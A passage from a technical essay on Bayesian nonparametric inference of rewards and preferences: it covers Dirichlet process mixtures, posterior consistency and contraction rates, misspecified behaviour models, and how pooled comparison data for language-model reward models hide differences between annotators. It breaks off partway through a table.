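Many analysts put a prior on α and infer it with the rest of the model instead of fixing it. Miller and Harrison conjectured that the inferred number of types could still be wrong. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) found conditions under which it converges to the true number as the data grow.

When α is fixed, the odds of two types against one are proportional to α. When α has a prior, α is replaced in those odds by its expected value given that everyone belongs to one type. This expected value shrinks as the sample grows, because a larger group without a second type is stronger evidence for a small α. If the prior on α is exponential with mean 1, the expected value is about 0.25 for twenty people, 0.12 for 1,000 and 0.07 for a million. The correction works, but it grows only logarithmically with the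 number of people.

Ascolani and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the true number of types goes to one if the following conditions hold:

- The prior on α has a density that behaves like a power of α near zero, and its upper tail is light enough.
- The noise has bounded support and a smooth density within it, as with uniform or truncated normal noise, and the analyst has its form exactly right.
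- The true types are further apart than the width of the noise, so that no reading could have come from two of them.
- G0 has a bounded density, and the true values lie inside its support.

They also prove that the count fails under the same conditions if α is fixed, so its success depends on putting a prior on α.

"Light enough" can be a strict requirement. In the worked example with uniform noise and one true type, a gamma prior on α needs a rate of at least 38, which means a mean of at most 0.026 if the shape parameter is 1. This minimum rate comes from the method of proof, so gamma priors with lower rates may also work. A uniform prior on any bounded interval starting at zero also meets the condition.

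The requirements on noise are a bigger obstacle for reward inference. For normal noise, Ascolani and colleagues prove that the count is right only in the artificial case where all the readings are identical. With Boltzmann choices, every demonstration is possible under every type, so the types are never completely separated, and the theorem doesn't settle whether a prior on α is enough to get the count right in a model like DPM-BIRL. But they show more generally, including for normal noise, that the probability of reporting too few types goes to zero.

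Later papers sometimes describe the result more broadly than this. *Consistency of Graphical Model-based Clustering* (2024) credits Ascolani and colleagues with resolving the issue. *Scalable Dirichlet Process Mixture Models with Unknown Concentration and Adaptive Covariance* (2026), which analyses gene activity in leukaemia, cites them for consistency but uses multivariate normal clusters, which the theorem does not cover. *CliPS* (2026) more modestly recommends Dirichlet process mixtures as one way to estimate the number of clusters, provided α has a prior.

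Whenever the posterior for the number of types settles on the true finite number, the posterior for α converges to zero, as Ascolani and colleagues prove under mild conditions on the prior for α. The model then assigns almost no probability to new types appearing. This conclusion comes from observing many people without finding another type, whereas an analyst who sets α to almost zero assumes it before observing anyone.

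### How large the error is in practice

A theorem about infinitely many people may matter little for a few hundred. In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) simulated two-dimensional data from four groups, three of which overlapped. The groups' shares were 44, 30, 25 and 1 per cent. They gave α an exponential prior with mean 1 and repeated each test on 50 data sets.

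With 500 observations, the Dirichlet process mixture gave some probability to more than four groups. With 10,000, it tended to overestimate the number of groups, and in some data sets the most probable number was above four. So a common prior on α did not prevent overestimation at 10,000 observations, which is more than most studies of behaviour have. However, the extra groups were small, and the main groups were largely right.

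Researchers usually report one representative grouping instead of the whole posterior. They choose one that is close, on average, to the sampled groupings, so the result depends on how they measure closeness. Chaumeny and colleagues found that a measure called variation of information, which compares how much information two groupings share, gave four groups in all 50 of the large data sets. In one example where it gave four groups, another common method gave 161. The choice of summary can therefore affect the reported number of groups more than α does.

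Ascolani explains this pattern theoretically for data from finitely many types. If α is fixed and large enough, the number of reported types grows in proportion to α log n, as it does under the prior, but the share of people outside the K largest types, where K is the true number, shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Ascolani calls the number of groups a "very peculiar" summary of the grouping because it counts a type with one member the same as a type with thousands. For a Pitman-Yor process, Ascolani conjectures that the K largest types would again contain nearly everyone, but that the number of reported types would grow like n^σ.

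Ascolani interprets the 1/√n rate to mean that the data determine the composition of the population down to shares of about that size, and that the prior strongly affects anything finer. For 10,000 people, 1/√n is 1 per cent, although the theorem does not give the exact boundary for a particular data set. It is hardest to tell whether a group is a real minority or an artefact when its share is much smaller than this.

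This limits the obvious remedy of ignoring tiny types. Miller and Harrison observe that many researchers already ignore them, but that doing so abandons the model they started with. A more systematic version removes small types and merges similar ones after the program has run. Alamichel and colleagues prove that it recovers the true number of types for Pitman-Yor mixtures as well as Dirichlet ones. The analyst still has to choose a threshold, and one high enough to remove a spurious type with one member also removes a lone dissenter. In simulations by Chaumeny and colleagues, the real group of 1 per cent survived summarising, but it had about 100 members and lay far from the others.

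An incorrect model of behaviour can distort the estimated number of types more than the prior on types does. Chaumeny and colleagues repeated the large test with a model that assumes the two measurements are uncorrelated within each group, which was false for one group. It typically took four components to fit that group, and even the best summary method gave seven groups in most data sets. Replacing the Dirichlet process with a prior directly on the number of types did not prevent this. Ascolani and colleagues expect even slight errors in the noise model to make the count grow without limit.

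Reward inference is very vulnerable to errors in the behaviour model, since nobody chooses exactly according to the Boltzmann formula. For instance, if people become careless towards the end of a demonstration, a mixture model may split one kind of person into several types to fit the pattern. These extra types would reflect errors in the behaviour model, and neither more data nor a better prior on α would remove them.

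Small tests of reward learning, such as Katupilla and Lakshminath's short runs with different values of α, can't separate these causes.

### Which uses need the count

Miller and Harrison attribute their result to a misapplication of Dirichlet process mixtures rather than a defect in them, because the models are very good at estimating the distribution of the data. If a program divides people with θ = 0 into one type at 0.01 and another at −0.02, its predictions hardly change. An analyst who wants to predict the next person's behaviour, the average θ, or the share of people with θ above 1 can average over all the sampled groupings without deciding how many types there are.

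This defence is convincing for prediction, but some decisions depend on the number of types. Chaumeny and colleagues mention precision medicine, where doctors match treatments to subtypes of a disease. Miller and Harrison discuss a study of 216 impalas from two subspecies, one of them rare. Biologists have used a Dirichlet process mixture to count the populations in such data, and officials may rely on these counts when deciding which to protect.

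The number of inferred types matters to anyone who reports it or designs one product or policy for each type. It matters most under a rule that treats types equally regardless of size. Suppose 1,000 people all have θ = 0, and the program puts 995 of them in one type and five in another. The extra type would barely change a prediction for the next person. But if each type gets one representative on a panel, the five people in the spurious type get as much influence as the other 995.

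## How fast the posterior settles, and on what

A Dirichlet process mixture can learn how a population behaves and still never settle on the right number of types. So anyone who claims that a posterior converges has to specify whether it converges to the behaviour, the reward function, the population distribution or the number of types.

### Consistency and contraction

To study convergence, statisticians suppose a true answer, imagine generating more and more data from it, and follow the posterior. The posterior is consistent at that truth if the probability it gives to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, tends to one. Vollmer (2013), in *Posterior Consistency for Bayesian Inverse Problems through Stability and Regression Results*, also defines a rate of convergence. The posterior contracts at rate εₙ if the probability it gives to answers within some constant multiple of εₙ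 of the truth tends to one as n grows. The analyst sets the concentration parameter α before seeing any data, so despite its name it does not measure this convergence.

Suppose an analyst takes n readings of one person's θ, each with variance 1, and starts from a standard normal prior. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1), so the contraction rate is n^(−1/2), and halving the error takes four times as many readings.

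A 1948 theorem by Joseph Doob covers nearly all priors. Under mild conditions, a Bayesian can be certain in advance that the posterior will converge to the truth, because the exceptions have prior probability zero. Which truths are exceptions depends on the prior. For a Dirichlet process, they can include every continuous distribution, since the process generates only discrete ones.

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain why consistency should matter even to Bayesians who doubt that a true parameter exists. Under mild conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when a Bayesian with any other prior can be sure of coming to agree about future observations with someone who uses the first prior.

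### How full support can fail

Suppose a person washes the dishes on any given day with probability 1/4, and an analyst records how many days each sinkful sits unwashed. These waiting times follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. In 1963 David Freedman constructed a prior over distributions of such counts that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution. The posterior still converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, so an analyst who used this prior would become certain that the person washes the dishes on three days out of four.

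A simpler prior shows how this can happen. It gives half the probability to the distribution with parameter 3/4 and spreads the other half over copies of the true distribution that stop at a maximum of N days, with weights proportional to exp(−2^N). Copies with a large enough N are arbitrarily close to the true distribution. But a single wait of 13 days rules out every copy with a smaller maximum, and the remaining copies have prior weights of around e^(−8192) or less. Twenty waiting times drawn from the true distribution typically include one about that long, and together they are only about e^44 times more likely under the true distribution than under the one with parameter 3/4.

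Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, so Diaconis and Freedman examined one that a statistician had proposed for practical use. The task is to find the centre c of a symmetric population from people's exact values. The prior for c is standard normal, and the prior for the distribution of people's deviations from c is a Dirichlet process, modified to make every draw symmetric. Its base measure is a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very long tails and density proportional to 1/(1 + x²).

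If values vary continuously, the model treats the deviations largely as fresh draws from the base measure, as in Ferguson's test of uniformity, so the posterior density of c is roughly its prior density multiplied by 1/(1 + (x − c)²) for each person's value x. The model also allows pairs of people to be mirror images around c, but Diaconis and Freedman show that these pairs can carry too little weight to help.

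Now suppose the true centre is 0, with half the people very close to 3 and half very close to −3. Each person lowers the log posterior density at c by an average of

H(c) = ½ log(1 + (3 − c)²) + ½ log(1 + (3 + c)²)

This is smallest at c = 2.83 and c = −2.83, where it is 1.79, compared with 2.30 at the true centre, c = 0. After 100 people, half on each side, the posterior density at either wrong value is more than 10²⁰ times the density at 0, although the prior for c favours 0. Each extra person near 3 then multiplies the odds of 2.83 against −2.83 by 34. The posterior usually favours one wrong value strongly, and the estimate jumps to the other when the majority changes sides.

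Diaconis and Freedman prove that this happens for some smooth populations with three peaks, the highest at the true centre. The ordinary mean or median would estimate the centre correctly. The Bayesian estimate does work if the population has a single peak, or if the base measure is normal, in which case H is a parabola with its minimum at the population mean. An analyst could easily regard the choice between a normal and a Cauchy base measure as a technical detail.

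Diaconis and Freedman accept that someone whose prior exactly expresses their beliefs need not worry about truths they consider impossible. But few people have exact beliefs about infinitely many quantities, and the two warn that in such problems "the prior can swamp the data", however much data there is.

### Prior probability near the truth

The usual repair measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p₀ is the true distribution of the observations and p is a candidate,

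KL(p₀, p) = the average of log(p₀(x)/p(x)) over observations x drawn from p₀

After n observations, the likelihood of a candidate p is typically smaller than that of the truth p₀ by a factor of about exp(n × KL(p₀, p)). Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that the posterior is consistent if the prior gives positive probability to the set of candidates with divergence below ε, for every ε > 0, and the data can distinguish the truth from candidates outside any neighbourhood of it. Candidates very close to the truth then lose likelihood more slowly than distant ones, so they eventually dominate the posterior even if their prior probability was tiny.

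The simplified waiting-time prior violates the first condition because every shortened copy gives long waits probability zero, which makes its divergence infinite. The Dirichlet process violates it for continuous populations because its draws are discrete. Its posterior still converges to those populations when the analyst observes exact values, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a mixture model, the noise gives every draw a density, so the divergence can be small.

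### Two theorems about inferred objectives

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its result as the first guarantee of this kind for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The method is for cases with few demonstrations of the task of interest but many from other tasks whose reward functions are known. In a hospital, for instance, clinicians' notes may state what each treatment was meant to achieve.

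The method replaces the Boltzmann likelihood with an estimate from the known tasks. It estimates how probable a state and action are under a candidate reward by measuring how often similar states and actions occur in demonstrations with similar known rewards. As the numbers of training and new demonstrations both grow, the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce nearly the same distribution of states and actions as the true one. This class can include rewards that differ only in states the demonstrator never visits, and the prior still determines how probability is divided within it.

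The theorem assumes that the prior satisfies Schwartz's first condition, that the possible rewards form a closed and bounded set, and that the known rewards cover this set well. It also assumes that the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour in the same way as the training demonstrators did, so it does not need a formula for the demonstrator's mistakes. Mandyam and colleagues assume that all of these demonstrators act well.

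The experiments used between two and four known rewards, far too few to cover the possibilities. In a grid with 25 separate rewards, the posterior mean would lead an agent to the correct corner but gave wrong rewards to some other squares. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the method generally did at least as well as an established one when there were fewer than 1,000 new demonstrations. The theorem does not give a rate, so an analyst can't use it to work out how many demonstrations are enough.

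Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, study someone who repeatedly solves optimisation problems with unknown weights in the objective. They scale the weights to length 1 to remove the ambiguity of scale. They consider two kinds of demonstrator. The first has fixed weights and finds the best decision, but the analyst sees that decision with random error, such as measurement error. The second has weights that vary randomly from one occasion to the next, and optimises perfectly for the current weights. In both cases the analyst has to know the form of the randomness.

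The posterior then converges to the true weights under four conditions:

- The problems vary enough that, for any wrong weights, some of them would have a different best decision.
- Different best decisions lead to different distributions of observations.
- Best decisions and their likelihoods change continuously near the true weights, with a bound on the divergence.
- The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true weights.

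There are finitely many weights, so full support is enough once the other conditions hold. The requirement for varied problems is more demanding. Suppose someone has an hour to divide between cleaning and cooking, and values a unit of cleaning three times as much as a unit of cooking. They spend the whole hour cleaning unless a unit of cleaning takes more than three times as long as a unit of cooking. If it never takes more than twice as long in the observed problems, every relative value above two predicts the same decisions. With random error in the observed decisions, an analyst could watch for years and still rely on the prior to choose between relative values of three and thirty.

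This theorem also lacks a rate. Vollmer's work on physical inverse problems, such as inferring the permeability of rock from pressure readings, suggests a way to prove one. He first shows how fast the posterior converges to the true pressure, then uses a stability result that limits how much the permeability can vary when the pressure barely changes. For rewards, the second step would have to account for the way errors grow when environments are nearly alike, which Cao and colleagues warn about.

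### Gaussian processes and smoothness

More is known when the data are noisy readings of the function itself. Let b be the smoothness of the true function, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it, and let d be the number of inputs. The best rate that any method can guarantee for all functions of smoothness b is

n^(−b/(2b + d))

Whether a Gaussian process achieves this depends on its kernel. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, show that a Matérn kernel of smoothness a has an error that falls at the rate

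n^(−min(a, b)/(2a + d))

This equals the best rate only when a = b. The table uses the formula with one input to show how many times more data it takes to halve the error.

| Kernel | True function, b = 1/2 | b = 3/2 | b = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, a = 1/2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Matérn, a = 3/2 | 256 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Matérn, a = 5/2 | 4,096 | 16 | 5.3 |

A kernel that is too rough wastes some data, but one that is too smooth can make learning extremely slow. These rates come from upper bounds on the error, but *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors* (Castillo, 2008) proves matching lower bounds in several settings, so the slow rates are not just a result of cautious proofs. More inputs also slow learning. With a = b = 5/2, halving the error takes 12 times as much data with four inputs and 64 times as much with ten.

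With a squared exponential kernel whose length scale is fixed, the posterior converges to any continuous function. But if the true function is rough, convergence is extremely slow, with the error falling only as a power of 1/log n.

This follows from writing the reward function as a sum of waves. Under this prior, the variance of a wave with frequency ω is proportional to exp(−ℓ²ω²/2). The data can move the estimate of a wave's amplitude away from zero only if n times this variance isn't tiny, which limits learning to frequencies up to about √(2 log n)/ℓ. Learning detail twice as fine therefore requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 100 readings to 100 million. Under a Matérn kernel with a = 3/2, the variance falls only like 1/ω⁴, so 16 times as many readings are enough.

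A shorter length scale raises this limit. In *Bayesian inference with rescaled Gaussian process priors* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2007), the analyst shrinks the length scale as data accumulate, which can give the best possible rate, but the right speed of shrinking depends on the smoothness of the unknown function. *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation Using a Gaussian Random Field with Inverse Gamma Bandwidth* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2009) removes this difficulty by putting a prior on the length scale, which is an inverse gamma distribution when there is one input. With this same prior, the posterior contracts at the best rate for every smoothness, up to a power of log n.

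Their theorem also covers yes-or-no data with a logistic or probit likelihood. It could therefore apply to a learner who repeatedly asks whether a randomly drawn option is better than one fixed alternative. It does not cover the exoskeleton studies by Baek and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, who fixed their length scales. It also does not cover GPIRL, which learns from demonstrations that involve planning and optimises its length scales instead of averaging over them.

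### Recovering a population from noisy readings

Learning how θ varies across people is harder than learning one person's θ, because the noise in the readings hides the shape of the population. Nguyen (2013), in *Convergence of latent mixing measures in finite and infinite mixture models*, measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far people's values would have to move, on average, to turn one population into the other. (He uses a root-mean-square average.)

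If the analyst knows an upper limit on the number of types, the error falls like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of people, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about 16 times as many people. For a Dirichlet process mixture with normal noise, Nguyen's upper bound on the error falls only like 1/√(log n), so halving it means raising the number of people to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Actual errors may be smaller, particularly if the population consists of a few types.

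Normal noise can make it hard to tell whether most people are completely indifferent to others (θ = 0) or nobody is. Suppose that in one population, two thirds of people have θ = 0, a sixth have θ = 1.73 and a sixth have θ = −1.73, while in another, θ has a standard normal distribution. The two populations have the same mean, variance and next three moments. With one reading per person and noise of variance 1, each person adds an average of only about 0.001 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true population, so it takes roughly 3,000 people for the expected evidence to reach odds of 20 to one.

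Observing each person for longer helps far more than adding people. With ten readings each, the noise in a person's average has variance 0.1, and about nine people are enough for the same odds, for a total of 90 readings instead of 3,000.

The form of the noise also affects the rate. *Convergence Rates for Latent Mixing Measures in Infinite Homoscedastic Location-Scale Mixture Models* compares normal noise with Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak. Smooth normal noise makes the distribution of readings easier to learn but the population behind them harder to recover. Earlier results for infinite mixtures, including Nguyen's, assumed that the analyst knows how large the noise is. The 2026 paper gives the first rates for when the size of the noise must also be inferred.

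Even demonstrations from infinitely many people may not determine how reward functions are distributed in a population. If there are finitely many states and actions and every demonstration has the same length, only finitely many different demonstrations are possible, and their frequencies cannot determine a distribution that may have any shape. Suppose each person chooses once between washing up and leaving, and half wash up. Everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer washing up and the other half leaving. Observing more people would only make the estimate of 50 per cent more precise, but observing a second choice from each person would begin to separate the two cases.

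### Narrow posteriors around the wrong reward

All these theorems assume that the model of behaviour is right. If it is wrong, the posterior usually still narrows. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics (2006)* proves that, under suitable conditions, it settles on the points in the prior's support whose predicted distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true one. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that when the model is wrong, prior probability near the closest point is not enough to guarantee this.

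Take a person for whom each dirty plate in the sink adds w = 1 to the advantage of washing up over leaving. The person also has a constant bias towards leaving, a habit with the force of one unit of reward that does not reflect anything they want. With β = 1, they wash up with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(w × plates − 1)))

This gives 50 per cent with one plate and 88 per cent with three. An analyst who doesn't know about the habit leaves out the −1 and infers w from an equal number of choices in each situation. The best fit is w = 0.54, which predicts 63 and 84 per cent. After 100 choices, the expected evidence favours 0.54 over the true value by about 340 to one. After 10,000 choices, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the true value is nearly 40 standard deviations from 0.54.

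The closest reward also depends on which situations the analyst observes. If there is always one plate, the posterior settles on w = 0, and the person appears not to care about dirty plates. If there are always three, it settles on w = 0.67. Two analysts who use the same prior but watch the same person in different situations could therefore reach precise but incompatible conclusions.

Suppose the analyst adds an unknown constant reward for leaving to the model. The posterior settles on w = 1 and a constant of 1, and the model predicts every choice frequency correctly. But the inferred reward includes the habit as if it were something the person wants. The divergence is zero, so more choices of this kind can't reveal the mistake. A system acting on the inferred reward would leave a single dirty plate in the sink about as readily as wash it, although the person would be better off with it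 clean.

The estimate for a whole population can also settle on the wrong value. Suppose people act more generously when someone is watching, which adds 0.5 to every reading of θ. A model that ignores this fits the readings perfectly with a population shifted by 0.5. If θ has variance 1 across people and the noise has variance 1, the standard error of the average falls from 0.5 with eight people to 0.03 with 2,000, but the estimated average is still 0.5 too high.

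## Preferences pooled from many people

Developers of language models learn what people want mainly from comparisons, not demonstrations. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model that predicts these picks. In the usual set-up, which *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formalises, each comparison goes to a random annotator, and the learning algorithm receives the answers without any information about who gave them.

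### The Bradley-Terry model and its mixtures

Most reward models for language models use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann likelihood for a single choice between two options, with β = 1. The log-odds of preferring A to B are r(A) − r(B), so the log-odds of preferring A to C equal those for A over B plus those for B over C.

A divided population breaks this rule. Suppose half the annotators give responses A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half don't care which they get. The first half prefer A to B 88 per cent of the time and the second half 50 per cent, which makes 69 per cent overall. The overall figure for B over C is the same. Both have log-odds of 0.80, so a Bradley-Terry model that fits them must predict log-odds of 1.60 for A over C, or 83 per cent. The true figure is 74 per cent, so the population as a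 whole doesn't follow the model even though each annotator does. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several.

A single reward fitted to pooled answers is a compromise that depends on which comparisons are in the data set. With enough data, it ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. Suppose there are two equally large groups of people and three responses. The first group gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. If the third response makes up 2 per cent of the alternatives and the other two are equally common, the fitted reward ranks the second response above the first. At 4 per cent, it ranks the first above the second. Collecting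 more data in the same proportions does not remove this dependence.

Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen with real opinions, using rewards they estimated for political groups from 1,519 survey questions. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136 of them.

### Ways to describe a divided population

One option is to fix the number of groups and fit a reward function to each. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this by expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting the groups' rewards. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models in a similar way. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets whoever deploys a robot choose the number of groups, because regulators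 may have to validate a separate policy for each. The method puts every user in the group whose reward best explains their labels, so someone who fits no group well is still served by the nearest one, and their labels help shape its reward.

A continuous description gives each person their own position instead of assigning them to a group. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a person's reward is a weighted sum of base rewards that everyone shares. Someone whose tastes depend on something the base rewards leave out can get only the closest available combination. Economists often also assume that the weights are normally distributed across people, which gives the population a single peak.

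*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It lets only the strength of preference, β, vary between people. Imai and colleagues draw β from a log-normal or gamma distribution, and report a gain of 11.2 points in aggregate performance for one small model. Because β is always positive, everyone in the modelled population agrees about which response is better. If half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, MixDPO can fit their answers only by treating the two responses as equally good.

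An ensemble is a short list of weighted reward functions that together reproduce how often people disagree. These functions need not correspond to people or groups, so a dissenter's answers change the frequencies slightly, but none of the functions has to represent that person's views. A Dirichlet process mixture can instead assign the dissenter to a new type and draw its reward function from G0, though it tends to assign such people to large existing types.

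Someone may also fit no group because they have no stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rates the same correct explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. An analyst who never repeats a question could mistake this inconsistency for a difference between people.

### Dirichlet processes in the study of choice

Economists and marketing researchers have put Dirichlet process priors on differences in taste for more than twenty years. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (Krueger, Vij and Rashidi, 2018) cites four earlier applications, all to consumer behaviour, the first from 2004. Its own data are 3,579 hypothetical choices between two routes, made by 455 German motorists. The routes differed in cost, driving time in free-flowing traffic, time in congestion, access time and the probability of a serious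 delay.

Krueger and colleagues used a normal base measure with a standard deviation of 5 (half-normal for tastes whose sign they fixed), allowed up to 150 types, and put a prior with mean 4 on α. They fitted each model ten times, each time to nine tenths of the data, and used it to predict the remaining tenth. The last column of the table shows their scores converted to the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the routes people chose.

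| Population | Log-likelihood per held-out tenth | Probability of chosen route |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same tastes | −171.9 | 61.9% |
| Normal distribution | −152.5 | 65.3% |
| 6 groups | −151.6 | 65.5% |
| 14 groups | −149.1 | 65.9% |
| Dirichlet process mixture | −147.8 | 66.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from letting tastes differ between drivers. The Dirichlet process does about one percentage point better than the normal model. Part of that gain may come from allowing a driver's tastes for different features to be related, rather than from the Dirichlet process's flexible shape. The normal model assumed those tastes were independent.

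The models differ much more in their estimates for unusual drivers than in their predictions. Krueger and colleagues report how much drivers value avoiding an hour of congestion under four models that let tastes differ. The median driver's value is between €11 and €17 under all four. At the 90th percentile, it is €25 under the normal distribution, €67 under the Dirichlet process, €107 under a log-normal distribution and €150 under the model with 14 groups. They attribute the Dirichlet process's shorter tail, compared with the log-normal and 14-group models, to the base measure. The data came from a study for Germany's federal transport plan, in which such values help determine which roads are built.

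They estimated α at 11.7 and reported an expected 44 occupied types. That number follows from α and the number of drivers, so it is not a count of distinct kinds of driver. When they simulated 2,000 people whose values of travel time formed a single peak, the same calculation gave 41 expected types.

Assuming that preferences are normally distributed across people can produce much larger errors than it did here. De Blasi, James and Lau (2010), in *Bayesian nonparametric estimation and consistency of mixed multinomial logit choice models*, simulated 500 people in two equal groups with opposite tastes, each choosing once from three options. For one set of options, the true probability of choosing the middle option was only 1.7 per cent, because almost everybody should choose one of the two extremes. The Dirichlet process model estimated this probability at 2.6 per cent, while the normal model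 estimated it at 33.5 per cent, about the one-third expected if people chose at random.

In a second simulation, 100 people made ten choices each, and tastes varied somewhat within the two groups. The true probability was 2.8 per cent, and the estimates were 5.2 per cent with a normal population and 4.9 per cent with a Dirichlet process mixture of normals. The shape of the prior probably mattered less because ten choices reveal a good deal about each person's tastes.

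Dirichlet process reward models for language models seem to be rare, and there may be none published with results. Current methods generally fix the number of groups, base rewards or ensemble members. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), for example, learns a set of directions in which preferences differ, and lists having to choose their number in advance as a limitation. *PersonalLLM* (2024) uses a parameter α to control how clustered its users are, but it simulates those users from ten existing reward models, so α is a setting for generating test data and not part of a prior fitted to people.

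### Different populations behind the same comparisons

A more flexible prior cannot recover information that pooling has removed. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) relies on an earlier result that infinitely many populations can produce the same comparison frequencies.

Three responses are enough to show this. Suppose people always answer according to their own ranking, and consider these populations:

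- Half rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
- Half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B.
- One sixth of people hold each of the six possible rankings.

Every comparison splits 50 to 50 in all of these populations, but B is the favourite of nobody in the first, half the people in the second and a third of the people in the last. Even unlimited comparisons cannot distinguish the populations if each comparison comes from a different anonymous person.

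The prior then determines which populations the posterior favours. One example is a Dirichlet process prior whose base measure gives the six rankings equal probability, with data in which every comparison splits evenly. As the number of answers grows, the posterior with α = 1 concentrates on populations that contain only two rankings, each the reverse of the other. The three such pairs are equally probable, so B is nobody's favourite with probability one third and the favourite of half the population with probability two thirds. With α = 30, the posterior spreads people over all six rankings, and B is the favourite of 33 per cent of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. An analyst could report a polarised population or a varied one from the same data, depending on α.

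Keeping two answers from each person is enough to tell the populations in this example apart. The share of people who prefer both A to B and B to C is one half in the first population, zero in the second and one sixth in the last. More than two answers per person may be necessary when there are more responses to compare or the answers are noisier.

Assumptions about the form of people's tastes can sometimes replace repeated answers from each person. For example, each person might say whether they would buy an item at one randomly chosen price. If they make no mistakes, the share who say yes at each price is the share who value the item at that price or more, and these shares give the whole distribution of values. De Blasi and colleagues state a general result of this kind for tastes that are linear in varied features, with one choice per person, but their proof covers only differences between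 populations that already show up in average choice frequencies. Linearity is also much less plausible for pieces of text than for prices and travel times.

The average reward can be as hard to recover as the distribution of rewards across the population. Suppose 51.4 per cent of answers favour A over B. Everyone may be nearly indifferent, with A better by 0.06 for each person. Or A may be better by 1 for 70 per cent of people and worse by 5 for the other 30 per cent, which makes B better by 0.8 on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

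Asking the same people twice would help distinguish the two cases, because people would repeat their answer 50 per cent of the time in the first and 72 per cent in the second. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same annotator to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, then use that estimate to correct DPO approximately.

They also describe an exact method for data in which a member of every group judges every comparison. The log-odds of all the groups choosing A rather than all choosing B equal the sum of their reward differences, so the average can be recovered from unanimous answers. In a test with three simulated groups that liked long, short and medium-length text, training on unanimous answers raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for a reward model, and from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for DPO. The method discards every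 comparison on which the groups disagree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, so must any loss that trains the language model directly and finds the right policy. Learning each group's reward separately and then averaging makes use of these comparisons, but requires training and storing more models.

### Matching the frequencies

Halpern and colleagues look for a weighted ensemble of reward functions that is pairwise calibrated, rather than trying to recover the population. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of reward functions that prefer one response matches the share of people who prefer it. They measure the error by the average squared difference between these shares.

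A small ensemble can approximate the preferences of a large population. Drawing k people's reward functions at random gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k for a pair A and B, where p is the share of the population that prefers A to B. This error is at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of 25 reward functions has a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points, however large the population is. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones.

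They tested this on four data sets, three with human annotators and one with answers generated by reward models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four reward functions often had a lower error than the best possible single reward function that always sides with the majority. That benchmark is modest, because a single Bradley-Terry model also predicts probabilities and could match many of the frequencies. But it wouldn't give a developer several distinct policies, which is the purpose of the ensemble.

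Several ensembles can be perfectly calibrated to the same data, so an ensemble's members are not evidence of which groups exist. In the example with three responses, an ensemble with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A matches every comparison in all three populations. But if each member chooses its favourite of the three responses, none chooses B, even in the population where half the people like B best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot settle such questions, and suggest asking people to rank several responses or pick the best of them.

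They also prove that removing the most extreme reward functions from an ensemble worsens calibration by only a limited amount. They present this as protection against views that most annotators would strongly reject. But they measure extremeness by how often a reward function disagrees with a random annotator, so the same step could remove a harmless minority taste.

### What people want and how to combine it

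An analyst who knew every person's reward function would still have to decide how to choose one response for everyone. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three groups of equal size and summaries of different lengths. The last three rows of the table apply different rules to the same rewards.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
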